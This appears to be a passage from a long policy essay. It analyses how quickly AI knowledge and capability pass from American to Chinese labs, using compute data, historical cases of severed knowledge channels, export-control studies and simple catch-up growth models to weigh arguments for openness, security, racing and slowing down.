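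If Ding is right, a rival that matches a leading model may still take years to get the same economic benefits from it. The same history is also a warning to leading countries, because the United States gained more from some technologies than the countries that were ahead in science. But his argument is about productivity over decades. An intelligence agency that wants to use an AI model for hacking can do so with a few skilled teams and enough chips to run it, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

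### Can copying make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that companies in their position probably could not make up for such a gap by copying the richer companies' innovations.

Better methods let a company get more from each chip, but they narrow the gap only if they help the poorer company more:

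effective gap = 10 × g / h

Here g is the factor by which new methods multiply the value of the richer company's compute, and h is the corresponding factor for the poorer company. If both companies learn from each other and g and h are both 3, the gap is still tenfold. If g is 2 and h is 4, the gap falls to fivefold.

Epoch AI gave several reasons to expect no large difference between the two. The richer company can copy too, especially when Chinese companies publish their methods and release their models. It can also hire researchers from poorer companies and universities. Some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so they help the richer company more.

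Copying also takes compute. A company that hears of a method still has to test whether it works with its own model and data. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which Epoch AI took as evidence that they still have to run experiments even when they copy. Some of those experiments may be original research they would do anyway, so these figures don't show how much compute copying saves. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during that time.

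A shortage of chips does, however, encourage companies to look for efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's techniques for saving memory. They can also take more risks because they lose less when a run fails. But Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model.

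Epoch AI thought poorer companies gained more from distillation than from copying others' methods. It described its evidence as limited and did not rule out a breakthrough that closes the gap. Its conclusion is still consistent with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models.

### Where Chinese companies get their chips

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China (presumably including American chips made in Taiwan). It estimates that the United States has only about 16 times as much to use, because China gets so many American chips. By the end of 2027, American chips should provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

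China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need, which limits its own chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and otherwise relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

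Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On those figures, 25 of Huawei's chips would match one of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. DeepSeek is nevertheless adapting its software to Huawei's.

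Chinese companies can buy some American chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government told AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. The companies then bought more than a million Nvidia cards that are designed for games and graphics and perform just under the export limits.

Others smuggle chips. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. That is small compared with the industry's spending, but it covers only one network.

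Renting is the largest foreign channel. The rules that stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies did not stop those companies from using them in data centers abroad. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases each holding 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data online could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring the model home.

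A company that rents chips can lose access to them. According to Tom's Hardware, the American government has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centers in the region now have spare capacity.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the capability lag do not all measure the same thing. The table includes a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max reshape the global AI landscape*.

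| What is compared | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware |
| Best closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Frontier and open-weight models, September 2026 | 3 to 6 | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware |
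| Closed models and two Chinese open-weight models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | AI Security Institute, cited by NDTV |
| American and Chinese models if distillation becomes harder | up to 9 | Tom's Hardware |

The lowest estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, some of which are American. They also leave out Chinese models whose weights are not public. The highest estimate, nine months, is a projection.

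Epoch AI's average uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index treats a model's score on a benchmark roughly as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here p is the score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The lag is the time between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given level.

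A small error in the index can greatly change the estimated lag. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025 scored 145.3, with a plausible range of 141.9 to 148.4. That range includes the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, and xAI's Grok 4, which came out 16 days before Qwen3. The American lead over this model might therefore have been two weeks or at least four months.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research program, found that the gap between the United States and China was almost five times as large on some measures as on others. It also found that companies reported scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers did. This inflation did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, so it alone should not make China look closer than it is.

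Training for particular tests could still make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, if Chinese companies do it more than American companies. The blogger gleech suggested that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, and noted that 01.AI's Yi scored lower on fresh data. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, its benchmark results looked level with those of American models released one to seven weeks earlier, but scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warned against taking the results at face value.

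Outsiders also can't test models that companies haven't released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, says in Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China might well have very good private models. American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The gap between the two countries' best public models could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their best models overall.

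### Why the capability lag does not reveal the knowledge lag

Even a perfect measure of the capability lag would not show how quickly knowledge reaches China. If the lag is seven months, a Chinese company might have learned a method within one month and spent the other six finding chips and training a model, or it might have taken six months to learn the method and one to use it. Better secrecy would do little to slow the company in the first case but could slow it a lot in the second.

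Anthropic may be an example of the first case within the United States. It released a reasoning model 165 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, but Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If the rumor is true, something other than not knowing the method caused nearly all of the delay. Anthropic might also have learned the method before DeepSeek did, even though DeepSeek released a model sooner.

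A chip shortage can lengthen the capability lag without affecting the knowledge lag. Postponing a release doesn't reduce what Zhipu's researchers know.

A rival can also match a result without learning how the leader got it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and its very speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as many. DeepSeek may have found a more efficient method, or saved compute by distilling other models. Outsiders can't tell how much its method has in common with OpenAI's.

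A team that knows the main idea may still get a worse result. Epoch AI estimated from a published chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

Dated records of what researchers knew, such as DeepSeek's early paper on reinforcement learning, are better evidence of the knowledge lag than release dates.

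## What happened when channels were closed

Outsiders rarely have dated records of what a rival knew, but they can see what happens when a war or a government suddenly closes a channel. If knowledge flowed to rivals automatically, closing one channel would make little difference, because they would get the same knowledge through another. Whether the people who lost access did worse work afterwards matters more than whether citations or sales fell, since a fall in those alone would show only that less was passing through the closed channel.

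Other things usually change at the same time, so economists compare people who depended on the channel with similar people who did not:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is the average result for people who depended on the channel, B is the average for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the channel closed. Suppose scientists who relied on foreign research went from ten papers a year to six, while other scientists went from ten to nine. The estimated effect is a loss of three papers a year. The method is reliable only if both groups would have changed in the same way had the channel stayed open.

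### Science during the First World War

In 1914 World War I split the leading scientific countries into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers. Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from the Central Powers until 1926, to punish them for helping their countries' war effort. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to measure how much scientists depended on research from the other camp.

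According to the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived, one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

In 160 leading journals, citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately, as they probably would have if scientists had been reading enemy work but refusing to cite it. Iaria and colleagues therefore thought that most scientists did not know about the new work. Research in the two camps also grew apart, judging by the words in paper titles.

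To find out whether closing the channels harmed research, the study compared fields that had relied on the best work from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on the best work from home. For example, American biochemists had relied on foreign research, while American biologists had relied on domestic research. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the enemy camp also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

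The war could have harmed some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to foreign journals. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate than other scientists. The results also held when they excluded chemists, who did much of the work on weapons.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the assumption. News of a discovery could have passed through Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, which were neutral, and the journals themselves eventually arrived, but these routes did not make up for the loss. Scientists with above-average output lost five to 15 times as many papers as the rest. Those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. A country that closes a channel may therefore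 do the most harm to a rival's strongest laboratories, which make the most use of the best foreign work.

The closure also hurt the countries that imposed it. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so an Allied boycott of Germany kept Allied scientists from some of the world's best research.

### Translated books after the fall of communism

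The fall of communism in Eastern Europe is the opposite case, in which a channel suddenly opened. Communist governments had controlled what publishers could print, including translations of Western books. Abramitzky and Sin (2014), in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, used data on 800,000 translations to study what changed after the collapse. Translations from Western languages into the languages of formerly communist countries quadrupled and quickly reached Western levels, with the clearest convergence in the applied and social sciences. Translations between the languages of communist countries fell by two-thirds.

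Readers had evidently wanted far more Western books than they got. The figures probably exaggerate how little Soviet scientists knew of Western research, because many of them could read English. Translated textbooks are also not state secrets, but the case shows that the receiving country can block knowledge too. The Soviet government restricted Western books in the same decades that its spies collected Western military technology. A country can therefore be good at stealing a few secrets while its ordinary engineers miss much that is freely available abroad.

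### Secret patents in the Second World War

A government can also close a channel by imposing secrecy on inventors. During the Second World War, the United States Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Each order halted the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad.

The economist Daniel Gross studied these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). They seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. But companies that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and other inventors built less on the secret inventions. The orders therefore kept useful knowledge from Americans too. Spies could still have obtained the inventions, so Gross's results do not show what the Soviet Union learned.

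### Fewer students and weaker ties between scientists

Relations between American and Chinese scientists worsened in the late 2010s, when American officials began investigating researchers' ties to China. In a 2024 study cited by Alfaro and colleagues, Flynn and coauthors found that ethnically Chinese students afterward became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and that scientists in China cited American research less. They also found that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent, which they attributed to a more hostile climate.

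In this closure, unlike the one in 1914, scientists could still easily get the papers online. Chinese scientists may have cited fewer American papers because they had fewer American colleagues to point them out, or because American work had become less useful or less fashionable to cite. Flynn and coauthors' working paper found no sign that citing less American research lowered the average output of scientists in China, so the measured loss of output was in the United States.

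The American government keeps an "entity list" of foreign organizations that need special permission to buy American technology. According to another study in the same review, by Cao and coauthors, Chinese companies patented less after being added to the list, but the whole decline came from companies that had previously collaborated with Americans. Both groups could presumably still read American papers and patents, so the collaborators probably patented less because they lost contact with Americans, which fits what Collins found about lasers.

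### More research in China, lower sales in America

In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian products that the Chinese military could also use. Liu and coauthors (2025), whose results Alfaro and colleagues summarize, found that research spending at affected Chinese companies then rose by 49.1 percent, patents by 41.3 percent and the number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Some of the new research was on technologies that the rule did not cover.

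Results like these do not show that export controls backfire, though critics often use them to argue that they do. The companies clearly tried harder, but we cannot tell from their spending whether they ended up with better technology than they would have had by buying American products and learning from them. A company that spends 50% more to reinvent something it used to import may only be getting back to where it was. Chinese patent counts are also a poor measure of progress. The review cites evidence that government targets led to a rush of filings at the end of each year, at the expense of quality.

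When China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, inventors around the world also did more work on ways to use less of them. People look for substitutes when they can no longer rely on a supplier, whichever country it is in.

Export controls also cost the seller money. Crosignani and coauthors found that American suppliers affected by recent controls lost sales and market value, while Chinese companies found other sources. They estimated the loss in market value at $130 billion in a 2024 version of their study, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the eventual loss could be larger or smaller.

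Sales lost to export controls can slow a company's progress as well as reduce its income. In industries such as chipmaking, companies cut costs and defects partly through experience, so a company that makes fewer chips learns less. Competitors in countries without such controls may take over its customers and gain that experience instead. Controls therefore work best when every country that makes the product takes part.

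### Are American and Chinese inventors drifting apart?

Using patent data, Han and coauthors (2024) found that American and Chinese technology became more closely linked in the early 2000s, but that these links have weakened in recent years. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found no such weakening of links in AI.

They trained a language model to recognize AI patents and found about 877,000 in the United States between 1976 and 2023, and 652,000 in China between 2010 and 2023. They then measured how readily Chinese inventors cited American patents. A plain count would be misleading because the number of patents available to cite has grown so fast, especially in China. Fang and colleagues therefore used a ratio:

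p = (n_US / x_US) / (n_CN / x_CN)

Here n_US and n_CN are the numbers of citations that Chinese patents make to American and Chinese patents in a given year, and x_US and x_CN are the numbers of earlier American and Chinese patents they could cite. If p is 1, a Chinese inventor is as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. Suppose Chinese AI patents cite American patents 300 times and Chinese ones 200 times, when there are 6 million earlier American patents and 2 million Chinese ones. Then p is 0.5, so the inventors favor Chinese patents even though most of their citations are to American ones.

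This ratio has generally risen since about 2005, as has the corresponding ratio for American patents that cite Chinese ones. Chinese AI patents cite American work more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively than other American patents do. This imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

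The rise on the Chinese side may partly come from the formula. If China granted another 2 million patents that nobody cited, p in the example would double to 1, even though Chinese inventors would still be citing the same American patents. China has granted many low-quality patents, so this could matter. It can't explain the rise on the American side, because uncited Chinese patents would lower that ratio. It also doesn't affect the comparison between Chinese AI patents and other Chinese patents, because both use the same totals.

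Fang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Han and coauthors because Han's study included many mature industries, where trade barriers may have weakened ties. This can explain only part of the difference, since Fang and colleagues also found rising citations outside AI. The two studies probably also differ in their data or in how they measure integration.

Their data also end too early to show much about the current restrictions. Patent offices often take two years or more to grant a patent, so many of the patents granted in 2023 describe inventions from before October 2022, when the United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips. The safest conclusion is that several years of tension before then did not stop Chinese AI inventors from building on American work. Published patents are easy to read from anywhere, so they are one of the hardest channels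 for a government to close.

### A model of how controls affect both countries

Studies of single restrictions tend to measure one effect at a time, such as the rival's research or the seller's losses. A model can combine them. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, a Peking University working paper, built one in which a country's technology improves through its own research and through what it learns from imports. In simplified form:

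ΔTₙ = Σᵢ eᵢₙ × sᵢₙ^ν × Nᵢ

Here ΔTₙ is the improvement in country n's technology, Nᵢ is the new knowledge that country i produces, and sᵢₙ is the share of country n's purchases that come from country i. The term eᵢₙ covers everything else that affects how easily knowledge passes between the two countries. The exponent ν determines how much learning depends on trade. The economists estimated it at about 0.31 by looking at how patent citations changed when trade grew for other reasons, such as cheaper air freight. If China halved the share of its purchases that came from the United States, it would learn about 19 percent less from American research.

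In this model, an export control causes Chinese companies to learn less because they import less, but it also makes research more profitable for them because they face less American competition at home. American companies lose customers and have less reason to do research.

Ma and colleagues then simulated a 30 percent American tax on exports to China in six sectors whose products have both civilian and military uses. The table gives the percentage changes in research and technology.

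| Sector | Chinese research | Chinese technology | American research | American technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Machinery | +0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Ships, aircraft and other transport | +7.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 | −0.8 |

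Technology gets worse in both countries in five of the six sectors. Chinese research rises clearly in only three, and it falls in computers and electronics, the sector closest to AI. One possible reason is that Chinese electronics companies use many American parts, so more expensive parts reduce their sales and the return on their research.

Real income falls by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. When the economists hold research constant, China's loss is 0.42 percent, so the extra Chinese research offsets only about a fourteenth of the loss. A 100 percent tax roughly doubles China's loss, to 0.82 percent, and leaves America's about the same.

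The model also helps explain the puzzle about the 2007 rule, because research and technology can move in opposite directions. In the model, between 1996 and 2007, when China was opening to trade, research grew more slowly in the Chinese sectors that faced the most foreign competition, but their technology improved faster because they learned so much from imports. Other studies of the period found a similar pattern. By the same logic, a company that loses access to American products could do much more research and still fall further behind.

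Export controls slow the rival in this model only because knowledge travels with trade. Ma and colleagues also analyzed a simplified version with two countries and no flow of knowledge between them. In that version, controls improved the rival's technology, because its companies did more research and had no foreign knowledge to lose. Something similar should happen if knowledge flowed freely regardless of trade, since controls would again take no knowledge away from the rival. People who believe the strong form therefore have good reason to oppose export controls on products whose main value to a rival is what it can learn from them.

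The best policy in the model depends on what the United States wants. If it cares only about its own income, the best policy is to subsidize exports to China, by 65 percent for computers and electronics. This raises real income by 3.95 percent in the United States and 6.49 percent in China. If it also wants to make China poorer, the best policy is to tax exports heavily enough to stop trade in the relevant goods. American income then rises by only 1.43 percent, while China's falls by 1.05 percent.

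I trust the direction of these results more than their size. In the model, the recommended subsidy increases American research on computers and electronics by 375 percent, which is hard to believe when experienced chip designers are so scarce. The simulated controls also raise tax revenue, which an export ban would not, so a ban may harm the United States more than the model suggests. The model also compares long-run outcomes without showing how many years they would take to arrive.

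### Which findings might not apply to AI

Chinese companies affected by the 2007 rule could often buy a similar product elsewhere or learn to make one. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace because few companies can make them. Alfaro and colleagues argue that controls can work when there are few suppliers and the target has little ability to develop substitutes. China only partly meets these conditions in AI, since it has few alternative suppliers but many capable engineers. Its companies will probably do more research in response to chip controls, as they did after 2007, but that research may take much longer to produce a substitute.

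In the Peking University model, imports affect research because companies can learn from them and because they compete with domestic products. AI companies also need chips to do their research, which is not true of most exports. A Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's chips may still learn almost as much about how they work, since it could already have bought one to study, but it can run fewer experiments and train only smaller models. The model leaves this out, so it may underestimate how much chip controls slow Chinese AI.

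Time also matters more in AI. The effects of the First World War built up over more than a decade. In most fields, a restriction that delays a rival by a year but spurs it to build its own industry would not be worthwhile, because the new industry would outlast the delay. In AI, such a restriction could be worthwhile to someone who expects the next two years to decide the outcome, but not to someone who expects the competition to last for decades.

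The First World War cut both sides off from research that scientists had wanted to publish. American AI companies now keep their methods secret but can still read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so they lose less by closing the channel than Allied scientists lost through the boycott. This advantage lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing. They could stop, either on government orders or because they have caught up and have more to lose from being copied. American start-ups that build on Kimi and universities that teach with Qwen would then need alternatives.

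## What the assumption is used to prove in a technology race

People draw at least four conclusions from the assumption that a rival soon learns whatever the leader knows: that the leader may as well publish its work, that it must cut its ties with the rival, that it must not slow down, and that it gains nothing by racing. The conclusions differ because people add a further claim, usually unstated, about whether the leader could stop the flow of knowledge or how fast the rival would advance without it.

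### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for openness in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward".

1. Rivals such as China are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are too poorly protected to stop a thief.
2. Closing American models would therefore fail to keep them from China, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.
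3. So the United States should release its models and stay ahead by making the best use of them.

This claim is only about stealing finished models, so it is narrower than the claim that all technical knowledge reaches rivals. It also treats a likely theft as if it had already happened. Even a successful thief would probably get a model later than someone who could download it on release day. Zuckerberg's claim about who loses from closed models has better support, since American universities and start-ups now depend on Chinese open-weight ones.

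Meta has changed course several times since. In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). In 2026 Meta at first declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. If safety was the reason, Meta must have thought that withholding the weights would make a difference. It released an open version that October, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

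In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but also that a lead of even two months is extremely valuable. If so, a company that gives away the country's best model gives up something valuable. He also credited export controls on chips with slowing foreign labs. He now seems to believe that ideas spread whatever anyone does but that hardware can be restricted, which is easier to defend than the claim that rivals get everything.

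### Closing the labs

Aschenbrenner thought better security could stop the leaks, so he reached the opposite conclusion. In *Situational Awareness*, he called for the labs to cut their data centers off from the internet, have researchers work in rooms built for classified material, and monitor staff constantly.

Aschenbrenner accepted that this might slow American research by a tenth, but he thought slowing down and keeping the results was clearly better for the country than moving at full speed and losing everything.

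His historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard, another physicist, persuaded him not to publish. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, partly because some German scientists suspected that impurities had caused the bad result.

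Some people go further and want to cut ties with China in general, for example by admitting fewer Chinese students. Their argument also assumes that the secrets reach China through those ties. Aschenbrenner's measures mostly concern people who already work in the labs, and most Chinese researchers in American AI have stayed in America.

### Why some say the leader can't slow down

80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The full argument has four steps.

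1. China is only a few months behind.
2. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
3. China would then take the lead.
4. An authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast, so the United States must not slow down.

The assumption that knowledge flows automatically supports only the first step of the argument. If China is close behind because it learns so much from America, one might expect China to slow down if America does.

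Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his 2026 essay, warning that delaying American model releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He conceded that taking more time over safety might be sensible if American labs were more than a few months ahead. But a lab can delay a release without slowing its research, and the delay also delays rivals' distillation of the model.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, answered that nobody has shown they could control systems far more capable than people. He called on governments to help bring about a pause (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If both countries paused, the second step would no longer apply.

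### The water-skier

In October 2026, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted, The Economist compared China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. A skier can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, so they speed up and slow down when American companies do. The leader would then gain little by racing and lose little by slowing down. The Economist said only that China might not overtake a slowing leader.

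AI Under Heaven also suggested that an American slowdown might do no harm, because Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after a new American model. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. But DeepSeek now knows that language models are worth building, and an American slowdown would not change that. The newsletter warned that if a Chinese lab managed to distill a model that could improve itself, China would never need to copy again.

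### A model of catching up

Economists have a simple model of a follower that learns from a leader:

A′/A = g + f × (T − A)/A

Here T is the leader's level of technology and A is the follower's. T grows at rate r, and A grows at rate A′/A. The follower's own research contributes g to its growth rate, and f measures how readily it learns from the leader. If the leader is 60 percent ahead and f is 1, learning adds 0.6 to the follower's growth rate.

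*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) introduced the model's learning component and argued that learning depends on education. *The role of human capital in economic development* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 1994) added the follower's own research. These papers sought to explain the growth of whole economies over decades, so the model is only a rough guide to AI.

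A follower that falls further behind has more to learn, so it grows faster. If r is higher than g, the gap eventually settles at the size where both grow at the same rate:

T/A = 1 + (r − g)/f

lag = ln(T/A)/r

Fully automatic flow means f is infinite. The ratio T/A is then 1 and there is no lag, however fast the leader moves.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose g is 0.4, f is 1, and r is 1 a year, which means the leader's technology improves about 2.7-fold each year. Then T/A is 1.6, and the lag is ln(1.6)/1 = 0.47 years, or 5.6 months.

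| Change from the example | T/A | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 5.6 months |
| The follower learns half as readily (f = 0.5) | 2.2 | 9.5 months |
| The leader slows by half (r = 0.5) | 1.1 | 2.3 months |
| The leader slows to less than the follower's own rate (r below 0.4) | – | The follower overtakes |

If the follower does no research of its own, so that g is 0, it never overtakes the leader. Even if the leader stopped completely, the follower would only get closer and closer.

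Overtaking also takes time. In the example, the follower would need about 20 months to catch up if r fell to 0.3, and about nine if the leader stopped completely. If the leader paused for one month, its lead would shrink from 5.6 months of its normal progress to 4.7. A year after it resumed, the lead would be back to about 5.4 months, because a closer follower has less to learn from the leader. On these numbers, a lost month matters less than Sacks suggested.

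### Why the follower's own speed matters most

Very different rivals could have the same lag of 5.6 months. One might do no research of its own and learn very easily from the leader, while another might learn little and do nearly everything itself. The table shows three followers that all start 5.6 months behind a leader whose r is 1.

| Follower's own rate (g) | How readily it learns (f) | Lag if the leader halves its speed | Lag if the leader doubles its speed | Lag if f falls by half |
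|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 6.3 months | 4.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.3 months | 5.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | Overtakes after about 15 months | 9.2 months | 9.5 months |

In the first row, the water-skier case, g is 0, so the leader's lead in months grows when it slows down and shrinks when it speeds up. In the last row, the people who say the leader can't slow down are right. The two sides could therefore agree on how far behind China is and still disagree completely about what would happen next.

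The water-skier argument has another weakness, even if g is low. In the middle row, doubling the leader's speed hardly changes the lag but raises T/A from 1.6 to 2.6. The follower is still about six months behind, but the leader advances much further in six months. That could matter in a conflict, where the side with the better system may care little how soon the other will match it.

The last column supports the case for better security. Halving f lengthens the lag to 9.5 months whatever the follower's own speed, so Aschenbrenner doesn't need to know g. These numbers also favor his trade of speed for security. In the middle row, measures that slowed the leader by a tenth would need to reduce f by only about 5 percent to keep the lead from shrinking. But the trade would fail if the rival learned mostly from products on sale or published papers, because locking down labs would not affect either.

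The case for openness depends on f being so large that publishing adds almost nothing to it. A lag of several months is evidence against this, though openness may still be worthwhile if it speeds up the leader's own research or has other benefits.

There is little evidence on g, though it is clearly above zero, because DeepSeek has invented methods that American researchers now use. ByteDance's founder says the company fell behind without distillation, which suggests that its own research and other sources of knowledge could not match the American pace, though they might match a slower one. 80,000 Hours estimates that computing power alone would leave China about 13 months behind, but this doesn't settle the value of g either, because it measures how far behind China would be rather than how fast it would advance.

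American policy also affects g, since American chips provide so much of China's computing power. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. A government that wanted to slow down safely could therefore try to slow its rival first. As 80,000 Hours points out, Sacks instead pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month matters.

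A joint slowdown would not depend on g in the same way. If r and g both fell by half in the original example, the lag would be 6.3 months instead of 5.6. The leader would have more time for safety work and still be ahead, provided it could trust the follower to slow down too.

### When a follower falls too far behind

The model assumes that a follower always learns more as the gap grows. That may be wrong, because a follower that is far behind may lack the skills or equipment to use the leader's latest methods. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the original model with one in which learning weakens over larger gaps:

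A′/A = g + f × (1 − A/T)

This version better fitted data on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. It implied that a country with too little education would keep falling further behind the United States. Benhabib and Spiegel identified 27 countries below the threshold in 1960, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years.

China's AI companies have enough education but are short of chips, and a shortage of chips might have a similar effect to a shortage of education. Suppose again that r is 1, g is 0.4 and the lag is 5.6 months. In this version f must be 1.6, and halving it would lengthen the lag to 16.6 months, compared with 9.5 months in the simpler model. If f fell below 0.6, the follower would never again keep pace. Restrictions could then achieve much more than the simpler model suggests.

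Both versions also treat r and g as fixed, but companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. Epoch AI expects this to favor companies with more computing power, because they can run more copies of the best models. The leader would then speed up as it pulled ahead. A rival with enough chips to run such a model could get much of the same benefit at once by stealing its weights.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

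*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies should try to lengthen their lead. It combines several of these arguments.

1. AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the military balance and let governments repress people on a new scale, so democracies need to lead.
2. Chinese labs have the talent to compete but lack chips, and have stayed close through smuggled and rented American chips and by distilling American models.
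3. Governments can close these channels, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
4. A long lead would also make AI safer, because labs in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed these channels, and China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the channels are still open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic therefore asks for stricter controls on chips, a law stating that large-scale distillation is illegal, and government support for exports of American AI.

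The target is ambitious. In the original example, f would have to fall by about 65 percent for a lag of 12 months and by 91 percent for a lag of 24 months. If all learning stopped immediately and g stayed at 0.4, the lag would grow by 7.2 months a year and take about two and a half years to reach 24 months. Stricter chip controls would also help by lowering g. Halving both f and g would produce a lag of 11.5 months.

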